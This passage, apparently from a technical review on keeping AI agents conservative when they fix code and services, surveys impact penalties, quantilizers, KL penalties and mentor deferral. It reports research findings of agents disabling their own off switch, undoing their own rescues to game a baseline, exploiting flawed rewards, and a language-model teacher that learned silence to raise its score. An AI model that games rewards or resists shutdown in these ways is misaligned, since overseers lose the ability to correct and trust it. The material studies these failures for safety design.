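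Source code rarely meets the second condition. A server is built from a definition, but a program's code is often the only complete description of what the program does. In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, Spolsky (2000) argued that old code looks messy partly because it contains years of bug fixes, which a rewrite throws away. His main example was Netscape, which rewrote its web browser and went almost three years without a major release.

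### What an agent should take from both norms

Both norms depend on having a known state to return to, which is the previous version of the code for a small patch and the old copy for a replaced server. The server's written definition is a further safeguard. Neither norm supports deleting something before its replacement works, and immutable infrastructure also rules out unrecorded repairs to a single machine.

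When an agent repairs code, it should submit only the fix and suggest other improvements separately. In an outage, it should first check whether a recent change could have caused the problem and whether undoing that change is safe now. If so, it can roll back and look for the cause afterwards. When the fault is on a server built from a definition, the agent should make the lasting repair in the definition. If an emergency forces it to patch the server directly, it should record the patch and add it to the definition, or the fault will return when the server is next replaced.

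An agent may not know at first whether a server is safe to replace, and wrongly deleting one can do far more harm than wrongly keeping it. Suppose that patching a replaceable server by hand creates an hour of cleanup, while deleting one that holds the only copy of some data creates 1,000 hours of recovery work. Deleting the server then creates less work on average only if the agent is more than 99.9 percent sure that it is replaceable. If the agent is less sure, it should treat each of the four conditions as unmet until it has checked, which may take only a few minutes.

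## Penalising side effects

Researchers have tried to build a preference for small changes into an agent's training reward by subtracting an impact penalty, a deduction for changing the world relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Designers can compute this penalty without knowing the smallest sufficient fix, which would make it useful for faults in large repositories and live services. However, most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used simple game worlds, so they are only indirect evidence about agents built on language models.

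### Task reward minus impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, started from the worry that a very powerful AI might pursue a simple goal in a drastic way. An AI that has to filter spam, for example, could shut down the internet. Nobody could list every side effect to forbid, so they proposed a general formula for what the AI should maximise:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact counts. Because u has an upper limit and R has none, no success could make up for an enormous impact.

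*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses the same idea for ordinary reinforcement learning. In its example, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer could penalise breaking the vase, but the robot could damage many other things in the room. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising any change to the environment, or giving the robot a limited "budget" of impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes low impact as the "do nothing else" part of a task. For a coding agent, the whole task would be to fix the bug and do nothing else.

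Most later proposals have the following form:

reward = r(sₜ) − λ × d(sₜ, s′ₜ)

The task reward is r, the current state of the world is sₜ, and the baseline state is s′ₜ. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and λ weights the penalty, as μ does.

A penalty, unlike a ban, can still let an agent make changes that the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would stop it from breaking eggs. Suppose instead that the agent earns 50 points for the omelette, loses 2 for the time it takes to walk around a vase, and loses 10 for breaking either the eggs or the vase. It then breaks the eggs and walks around the vase.

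In code repair, if d counted changed lines, any positive λ, however small, would favour the one-line patch for the off-by-one error over GPT-5.4's 60-line version.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues point out that this gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including natural ones and those that people make. On a live service, customers place orders and colleagues release new code while the agent is working. An agent penalised for all of these changes would earn more reward by blocking them.

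The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein define it as the world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. Orders and releases would have happened in that world too, so they add nothing to the penalty. But this baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own success, a behaviour researchers call offsetting. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and an agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase is intact. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt.

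*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. This baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent may be penalised once for moving the vase, but not for leaving it there afterwards.

A timeline makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an agent starts work on a service at 9:00 and changes a setting at 9:05. A colleague releases new code at 9:10, and the agent restarts a server at 9:20.

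| Baseline | What the service at 9:20 is compared with | Changes that count |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The service at 9:00 | The setting, the release and the restart |
| Inaction | The service at 9:20 if the agent had never acted | The setting and the restart |
| Stepwise inaction | The service at 9:20 if the agent had skipped the restart | The restart |

A reward that deducts for the number of changed lines is an impact penalty with a starting-state baseline. While the agent works on its own copy of the code, which nobody else is editing, this baseline is the same as the inaction baseline, so its main weakness does no harm. The choice of baseline matters more in live systems, which change all the time.

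### Three ways to measure the difference

The number of differences between two states depends heavily on how one describes them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which could count as a constant environment or as one that never stops changing. They also considered penalising an agent's influence, using a measure from information theory, but under that measure the ability to press a button that cuts power to a million houses would count as only one bit. The main alternatives measure what the agent can still do after an action.

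Unreachability asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of a state y from a state x as the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy. N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes long journeys count for less. If the journey takes three steps and γ is 0.9, reachability is 0.73. If there is no way back, it is 0. The deviation is then:

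d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

This measure does not reflect the size of a side effect. If an agent breaks one vase, it cannot return to the baseline state, so the deviation is already at its maximum of 1, and breaking a hundred vases would not increase it.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed to correct this, looks at every possible state s and averages the losses in reachability:

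d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a service has |S| = 100 states, all reachable if the agent does nothing. Deleting an old log file puts two of them permanently out of reach, while deleting the database puts 90 out of reach. If the agent cannot get back to the baseline in either case, unreachability is 1 for both deletions. Relative reachability, without discounting, is 2/100 = 0.02 for the log file and 90/100 = 0.90 for the database.

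Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent does not pursue these goals. They serve only to measure how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the formulas are:

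PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

In the last line, R(s, a) is the task reward. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The method assumes that the designers' stated reward may be wrong and that nobody has written down the right one. Turner and colleagues argue that many goals depend on the same things. Spilling paint in a factory, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve many different goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to achieve the one its designers intend.

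### An AUP penalty for a fix and a rebuild

In this invented example, an agent can repair a service with a small fix or by rebuilding it. The auxiliary goals are three other things the owner might want later:

| Auxiliary goal | Value if the agent does nothing | After the small fix | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export the customers' order history | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Trace past changes in the logs | 8 | 8 | 3 |
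| Run another service on the same machines | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The scale is 10 + 8 + 5 = 23. The small fix uses a little spare memory, which lowers the third value by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Its scaled penalty is 1/23, or about 0.04. The rebuild lowers the values by 8, 5 and 5, so its scaled penalty is 18/23, or about 0.78.

Suppose either repair earns a task reward of 1 and doing nothing earns 0. If λ is 1, the small fix is worth 0.96 and the rebuild 0.22. If λ is 2, the small fix is worth 0.91 and the rebuild −0.57, so the agent would rather do nothing than rebuild.

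AUP measures something closer to the reach and reversibility of a change than to its size, since the calculation does not include the number of lines or commands. A rebuild that takes one short command gets a large penalty if it destroys a lot, while a 500-line renaming gets almost none if everything still works afterwards.

### What went wrong in the gridworlds

Both groups tested their designs in gridworlds, small boards of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. These worlds are far simpler than any real system, but they show clearly which design choice leads to which mistake:

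| Design choice | What the agent did | What avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | Took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it | Either inaction baseline |
| Inaction baseline | Rescued a vase, then put it back on the belt to break | Stepwise inaction |
| Unreachability | Pushed a box into a corner, where nobody could get it out | Relative reachability or AUP |
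| Counting only losses | Disabled its own off switch | Counting gains as well |

Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of the three baselines and three deviation measures. For each penalty they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best, so a poorly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the unwanted behaviour as 0.

In the sushi world, the agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the dish. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8. Adding a starting-state penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility made the behaviour worse, reducing the score to 0. A penalty based on unreachability did not have this effect, but only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and could not influence the agent.

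In the box-pushing test, the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline. The agent could not restore the exact starting position after pushing the box in either direction, so it received the same penalty for a recoverable position as for an unrecoverable one, and took the shorter path. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored almost perfectly.

Every penalty with the stepwise baseline avoided offsetting, as did undiscounted relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline. That version penalises only irreversible losses. Since the agent can always put the vase back on the belt, lifting it off incurred no penalty, so the agent had nothing to offset.

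Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. With the stepwise baseline, AUP got the best possible outcome in all five, while an agent without a penalty did so in two. They then changed one design choice at a time. With a starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt.

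The off-switch gridworld shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. An agent that has shut down cannot achieve any goal, so disabling the switch raises all the auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. A penalty that counted only losses would be zero for this action, but AUP counts the increase as a large impact, which gives the agent a reason to leave the switch alone.

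### AUP in a larger world

SafeLife is a game in which an agent moves around a large grid of coloured cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced the game, concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large. The gridworlds had dozens of states, whereas SafeLife has billions.

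Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made AUP work in such environments with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent explore at random, trained a small network to reduce each observation to one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent then had to build or remove certain patterns, and they measured how much it disturbed unrelated green patterns. They also tested a simple penalty that counted how many cells differed from their starting state.

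| Task | Side effects with AUP, compared with no penalty | Task reward with AUP | Simple count of changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
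| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

The simple count of changes failed in the last task, the only one where the world changed a lot by itself. In the other three, it limited side effects well, although the agent completed less of its task. This suggests that counting changes may be good enough for a repository, which doesn't change by itself while the agent works, but not for a live service.

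### When doing nothing is harmful

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reviewed the known weaknesses of these penalties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). One is that doing nothing is not always safe. An agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably cause a crash. Doing nothing during an outage leaves customers without the service and may let the damage spread.

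Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that it should represent only what happens by default. If the agent did not cause the outage, the outage is not one of its side effects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this research as a reference for measuring impact, not for judging performance. On this view, the task reward, rather than the baseline, gives the agent its reason to repair the service.

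But with AUP, a harmful baseline can reverse the ranking of two repairs. Suppose the fault in the earlier example will destroy most of the service's data unless somebody acts, so the values after doing nothing are now 2, 3 and 0. The rebuild deletes the same data and also leaves 2, 3 and 0, so its penalty is zero. The small fix saves the data and leaves 10, 8 and 4. Its penalty is 8 + 5 + 4 = 17, which becomes 3.4 when divided by the scale of only 5. If both repairs earn the same task reward, AUP now scores the rebuild higher at any positive λ, because saving the data counts as an impact.

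One reply is to count only losses, as relative reachability does. The small fix would then get no penalty, but neither would the rebuild, since it destroys nothing that would have survived if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues described a similar problem in 2018. If a car would crash without the agent's intervention, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

Counting only losses also removes the protection that AUP gave in the off-switch experiment. An operations agent that grants itself wider permissions can achieve more and loses nothing, so it incurs no penalty. Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent should avoid positions from which it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Broad permissions on a production system put an agent in a similar position, so it is useful to penalise the agent for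 gaining them. However, it is hard to penalise an agent for gaining power without also penalising it for restoring a service to its owner.

Comparing each repair with the service as it was just before the fault works better. The values are then 10, 8 and 5 again, and the penalties return to 1/23 and 18/23. This baseline also counts anything colleagues have changed since the fault began, so it suits short incidents better than long ones. Amodei and colleagues mention another possible baseline, a policy known to be safe even if it isn't the best. In an outage, this could be calling the on-call engineer and waiting. Lindner and colleagues agree that experts could design such a policy, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible.

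The deviation measure can also penalise harmless changes more than harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Similarly, a penalty for each deleted file would lead an agent to delete one customer database rather than a thousand temporary files. Designers can give some losses more weight, but they then have to specify what is valuable, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

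### Effects that come later

Suppose an agent switches off a job that deletes old log files. Nothing visible happens for three days, and then the disk is full. A stepwise comparison shows no difference on the first day, and by the third day the disk would fill up even if the agent did nothing more.

Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues address this with rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent acts and then does nothing more, and what happens if it does nothing from the start. In the off-switch gridworld, suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is still running, and γ is 0.996. Without rollouts, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points, and doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the calculation has the agent disable the switch at the next opportunity. The penalty is therefore only 1. With rollouts, the agent that keeps doing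 nothing is shut down, so the penalty is close to 250. In the experiments, a version of AUP without rollouts did disable the switch.

Rollouts require a model that predicts what will happen. The gridworld experiments used a perfect simulator, but nobody has one for a large production service. A test copy of the service could be used instead, though it would not reproduce everything that real users do.

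Simulating inaction also makes sensible plans look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jumping agent that cannot prepare to land because the simulation assumes it does nothing after take-off. The same problem arises when an agent moves a shop's database by stopping new orders, copying the data, and then allowing orders again. If the simulation ends the agent's work after the first step, the shop appears to stay closed forever. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would do next, which works only as far as one can predict and trust the agent's plan.

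An agent sometimes needs to undo its own changes to prevent side effects. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that has to open a door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent once, for opening the door, and then treats the broken vase as the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. For the same reason, an operations agent that had to silence a service's alerts during a repair would have no incentive to switch them back on. AUP could even penalise it for doing so, because working alerts make more goals achievable.

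For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended running the baseline from the beginning after all. An agent would then do better by closing the door, but it could again have a reason to break the service it had repaired. Lindner and colleagues describe the proposed remedy as continuing to give the agent the task reward for as long as the vase, or the service, stays intact. They object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to justify other side effects, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being shut down. They suggest using a map of causes and effects instead. The agent should leave the consequences of its goal alone, such as customers being able to order again, but reverse the steps it took to get there, such as silencing the alerts. They regard this as an open problem for tasks without a clear end state.

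### Penalties for language-model agents

AUP also requires someone to choose the auxiliary goals. Random goals worked surprisingly well in the gridworlds, where as few as five were enough in one test. In SafeLife, one goal worked well and adding more did not reliably help, which surprised the researchers. In 2019, Turner and colleagues expected a few task-related goals to work in more realistic settings. For an online service, these might include restoring a backup, releasing an update, and passing the tests of teams that depend on it. The service's owner could write such a list quite easily, but the penalty would miss damage that affected none of the listed goals.

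Estimating the values is harder. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a system with 1,000 states has a million pairs. AUP avoids this comparison, but in SafeLife it still took a million training steps to learn the values for one auxiliary goal. A language-model agent can type any command, and it has no ready-made estimate of how each command would affect, for example, the owner's ability to export the order history next month.

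Recent work on language-model agents mostly uses simpler substitutes. *POLAR* gives credit for reversible actions, a practical version of reachability that requires a description of the available tools instead of a trained value function. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates changes to an agent's own context, which can always be undone by cutting the text back, from changes to the outside world, which can be only partly undone. Penalising only the outside changes would let an agent read as many files as it needed before editing one.

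*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels every tool by its effect. Each tool either just computes something, reads data, writes data in a way that can be corrected later, or does something destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. Each tool also lists the resources it reads and writes. A program can then replay an agent's actions and check whether the user confirmed every destructive one, without value functions or human judges.

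They used these labels to train small language models. On familiar kinds of tasks, training on good examples raised one model's success rate from 53 to 99 percent, and further training to suppress bad actions added nothing. With unfamiliar tools, the models asked for confirmation much less often, partly because they had learned to link asking to the tools' names rather than to what the tools do. These results cover only small models, but they suggest that punishing side effects may be less effective than showing an agent what to do instead.

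*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) provides a more direct test. A penalty for harming an absent team cut the share of harmful changes to shared code from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the share of tasks in which agents helped each other also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. The penalty covered a specific kind of harm that tests could detect, so the result does not show that a penalty on impact in general would work as well.

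### How heavy the penalty should be

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it may not be safe to set the penalty weight in the obvious way, by starting so high that the agent does nothing and lowering the weight until the agent becomes useful. The useful range of weights could be so narrow that one small reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no useful range if any noticeable action leads to large changes in the world.

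Lindner and colleagues expect this problem in systems that are very sensitive to small disturbances. Restarting one server, for example, can change which machine handles each of thousands of later requests. If the penalty counts all these differences, either the agent does nothing or λ must be so low that the penalty no longer prevents real damage. One response is to describe the world more coarsely, for instance by error rates and stored data instead of individual requests. Another, which goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the agent. Any exact sequence of requests is unlikely in either case, so the agent would not be penalised for changing it.

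The SafeLife researchers raised the penalty weight λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. They explain that if side effects are penalised too heavily too soon, an agent learns to do nothing before it can find a better way of doing its task. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes a similar risk for language models, which may learn to avoid tools if training penalises tool use heavily from the start. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) shows that the weight can also be adjusted after training, while the agent is in use, to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

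## Staying close to a trusted policy

An impact penalty requires a way to measure what an agent has changed in the world. The alternative is to limit how far the agent departs from behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. A conservative policy does this by keeping the agent's choices close to those of a trusted policy, or by handing a decision to someone else when the agent is unsure. Turner and colleagues call AUP "conservative agency", but they use the term for limiting the agent's effects.

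The trusted policy, also called the base policy, might describe how a company's engineers respond to outages, or it might be a language model before reinforcement learning. If engineers almost never delete a database to fix a slow page, an agent that stays close to their behavior will almost never do so either, even if nobody listed deletion as a side effect. But an agent that copied the base policy exactly would never improve on it, so every method has to let the agent depart from it to some extent.

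### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 conference, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by their expected score on the task. It keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the base policy's choices, then picks one of these at random, in the same proportions as the base policy. When q is 1, it imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-ranked action that the base policy ever takes.

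Let π₀(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy. The kept actions have a total probability of q, and their new probabilities have to add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each by q:

P(a) = π₀(a) / q for kept actions, and 0 for all others

No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy π₀. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this bound also holds for an action that straddles the cut-off. Only part of that action's base probability counts towards q, so its new probability is below π₀(a)/q.

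The limit applies to harm as well. If c(a) is the cost of an action and no cost is negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy

This holds for any such cost, so nobody has to say in advance what could go wrong. According to MIRI, no other strategy that keeps costs this low has a higher expected score.

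The four options for a failed service show what the limit allows. Suppose that engineers recreate the environment in 2 percent of such cases, and that an agent ranks the options by their chance of repair:

| Option | Chance of repair | Engineers | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and recreate the environment | 97% | 2% | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| Correct one configuration value | 90% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
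| Roll back the last release | 80% | 40% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait | 0% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall chance of repair | | 70% | 89% | 91% | 97% |

When q is 0.1, the top tenth of the engineers' choices includes all of the 2 percent in which they recreate the environment. The other 8 percentage points come from the 40 percent in which they correct the value. The agent therefore recreates the environment in 20 percent of cases, the most that the limit allows. A q of 0.5 looks better here because it brings most of the improvement in repairs. Lowering q to 0.1 adds less than three percentage points to that improvement and makes the agent recreate the environment five times as often.

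The 2 percent is an average, and engineers probably rebuild mainly when the data is stored elsewhere and the environment's definition is complete. An agent whose base policy uses only the average could rebuild in the wrong cases, so a better base policy would take the circumstances into account. If engineers would rebuild in only 1 in 10,000 cases where the environment holds the only copy of some data, a 0.1-quantilizer would rebuild in at most 1 in 1,000 of them.

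MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated decisions. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 commands separately with q at 0.5, a particular sequence of commands can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the trusted policy. Ranking complete sequences would keep the factor at 2, but there may be too many sequences to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for decisions with many steps, but the algorithm requires a finite list of the system's possible states.

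For code, a rough substitute is to sample several complete patches from the base policy and submit the one that scores best. With ten samples, no patch can become more than ten times as likely, because it first has to appear among the ten. A type of patch that the base policy writes 2 percent of the time would be submitted at most 18 percent of the time.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. Agents that maximised the reward exploited the flaw in all three, and quantilizers did better. However, quantilizers clearly outperformed plain imitation only with a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. These quantilizers were approximations trained on a limited number of recordings, which may explain some of the gap.

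The guarantee also requires that the people who provide the examples behave acceptably in whatever respects the reward leaves out. For a coding agent rewarded for passing tests, the engineers' own patches must rarely do the kinds of damage that tests miss.

### The KL penalty

A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that developers of language models already use a penalty to keep a model near its base policy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on human feedback typically includes this penalty because the model might otherwise exploit errors in the reward. The training then maximises:

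E[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here y is a complete answer, such as a patch, and r(y) is its reward. E is the average over answers from the trained policy π, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats, which is zero when the two policies are identical. In practice, training software estimates it token by token.

The divergence is an average over what the trained policy does, so a rare departure from the base policy adds little to it. Suppose an agent takes some action a small fraction α of the time, and the base policy takes it much less often, with probability b. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the divergence is then about α × ln(α/b). The logarithm grows slowly, so making b a thousand times smaller adds only about 6.9α to the divergence.

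The next table compares two ways in which an agent could start recreating environments more often. It also gives the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which adds up π(y)²/π₀(y) and subtracts 1:

| Change in how often the agent recreates environments | Increase | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 20% | 10 times | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 10,000 times | 0.08 | 100 |

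The KL penalty is lower for the second change, even though the agent has started doing something the base policy almost never does. A 0.1-quantilizer would limit that action to one case in 100,000. The χ² divergence is higher for the second change, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that it often worked better than KL at preventing agents from exploiting flawed rewards.

The weight β matters a great deal. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

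π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

This policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. In the four-option example, if the reward is the chance of repair, the agent recreates the environment 7 percent of the time when β is 0.1 and 98 percent of the time when β is 0.01.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends a β of at least 0.001 to prevent runs in which the reward keeps rising while results on separate evaluations get worse. That may be enough to prevent such runs, but it offers little protection against drastic actions. With β at 0.001, an action that the base policy takes once in a million cases becomes almost certain if it raises the chance of passing the tests by two percentage points.

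Kwa and colleagues also prove that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the base policy while being no more useful. A pass-or-fail reward avoids this case because it has an upper limit, but a repair that destroys something the tests do not cover can still earn the full reward.

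Another problem arises when the base policy predicts what trusted people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a careful predictor cannot rule out an action just because it has never seen anyone take it. It therefore gives some probability to actions the trusted people would never take, and reinforcement learning can make them more likely.

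In one experiment, researchers trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a chat. The agent's reward rose with how positive the student's replies sounded, and its total divergence from the base model had a fixed limit. With a limit of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences accounted for much of the allowed divergence. After that, silence fitted the pattern of the conversation, so continuing it added little.

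With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction with moderate success. Ten nats are enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model shows it in one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that real teachers stay silent like this even that often. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the base model to the 10-nat agent about 85 percent of the time.

For a similar reason, an operations agent could delete an environment while diverging little from the base policy. The command is short, and once the environment is gone, the base policy would rebuild it anyway. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence rather than the average per token. In a long session, the average makes a single drastic step look negligible.

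### Pessimism and deferring to a mentor

An agent can also be cautious about its own understanding of the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent that weights many models of the world based on how well each has predicted events so far. If the agent is 95 percent pessimistic, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until they cover more than 95 percent of the total weight. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models.

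Suppose an agent gives 90 percent weight to a model in which an environment's written definition is complete, and 6 percent to one in which it lacks an important access rule. Recreating the environment is worth 0.97 in the first model and 0.30 in the second, while correcting a setting is worth 0.90 in both. Recreating the environment looks slightly better on average, at 0.93, but the pessimistic agent corrects the setting because recreating is worth only 0.30 in the worst case.

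The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Before each action, the agent randomly picks a world model and a mentor model, according to their weights, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. Disagreement between models therefore leads to deferral by lowering the worst-case reward.

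Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Its models include one that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can rule this model out beforehand, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero. In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often.

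These results rest on the strong assumptions that one of the agent's models is exactly right and that the real reward always stays above zero. The event also has to be simple enough for the models to recognise, and the guarantee does not stop the mentor from causing it. The calculation is intractable in general, so nobody can run this agent on a realistic system.

The guarantee's most important limit for repairs is that it covers only things that have never happened. If engineers have recreated environments before, the agent may do so too. Deleting the only copy of customers' orders may have no precedent, in which case the guarantee covers it even if nobody has described the danger.

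Cohen and colleagues recommend a related method, an imitator that asks for help directly when its models of the trusted person disagree. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and asks for help with the probability left over:

| Action | Model 1 of the engineer | Model 2 of the engineer | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one configuration value | 70% | 60% | 60% |
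| Roll back the last release | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Recreate the environment | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | 20% |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real engineer would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one relative to the engineer. In theory, this solves the problem of the silent teacher, but nobody knows how to build the imitator efficiently. Training several models and comparing their predictions may be a start, though the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

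### When the trusted policy over-edits

All these methods work less well if the base policy has bad habits. A language model that learned mostly from complete programs may tend to write code whole, even when asked for a repair. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) measured three of Alibaba's Qwen models before training them further. The models edited 7 to 15 lines on average to fix bugs that required changing a single line, and only 36 to 50 percent of the edited lines were necessary.

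A base policy might rewrite the whole function in 90 percent of its repairs and make a small fix in the other 10 percent, with both kinds always passing the tests. If the tests are the only score, all the patches tie, and a quantilizer that breaks ties in proportion to the base policy still rewrites the function 90 percent of the time. If the score also favours small edits, a 0.1-quantilizer can choose a small fix every time. But if the base policy made small fixes in only 2 percent of cases, the quantilizer could raise this to 20 percent at most, because the tenfold limit that keeps rare deletions rare also applies to small fixes.

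The KL penalty also fails to favor small fixes over rewrites that earn the same reward. The best policy multiplies the trusted policy's probabilities for equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also finds. If the trusted policy produces nine equally rewarded rewrites for every small fix, the best policy keeps that ratio whatever the value of β. Deducting reward for larger edits would change the odds, but the KL penalty would work against that change.

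Cohen and Hutter's agent does not copy its mentor, so it could prefer the small fix if one of its plausible models predicted that a rewrite would lower the reward. When every model predicts that both patches pass, it has no reason to prefer either. The imitator that asks for help would copy the mentor's habit of rewriting functions without asking, because its models would all predict that habit.

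Staying close to the base policy may still prevent over-editing from getting worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) found that over-editing grew worse when the reward covered only correctness, and Zhan and colleagues found that this kind of training lowered the share of necessary lines in all three models. A tight limit could reduce this decline, but it would not make a model edit more sparingly than it did at the start.

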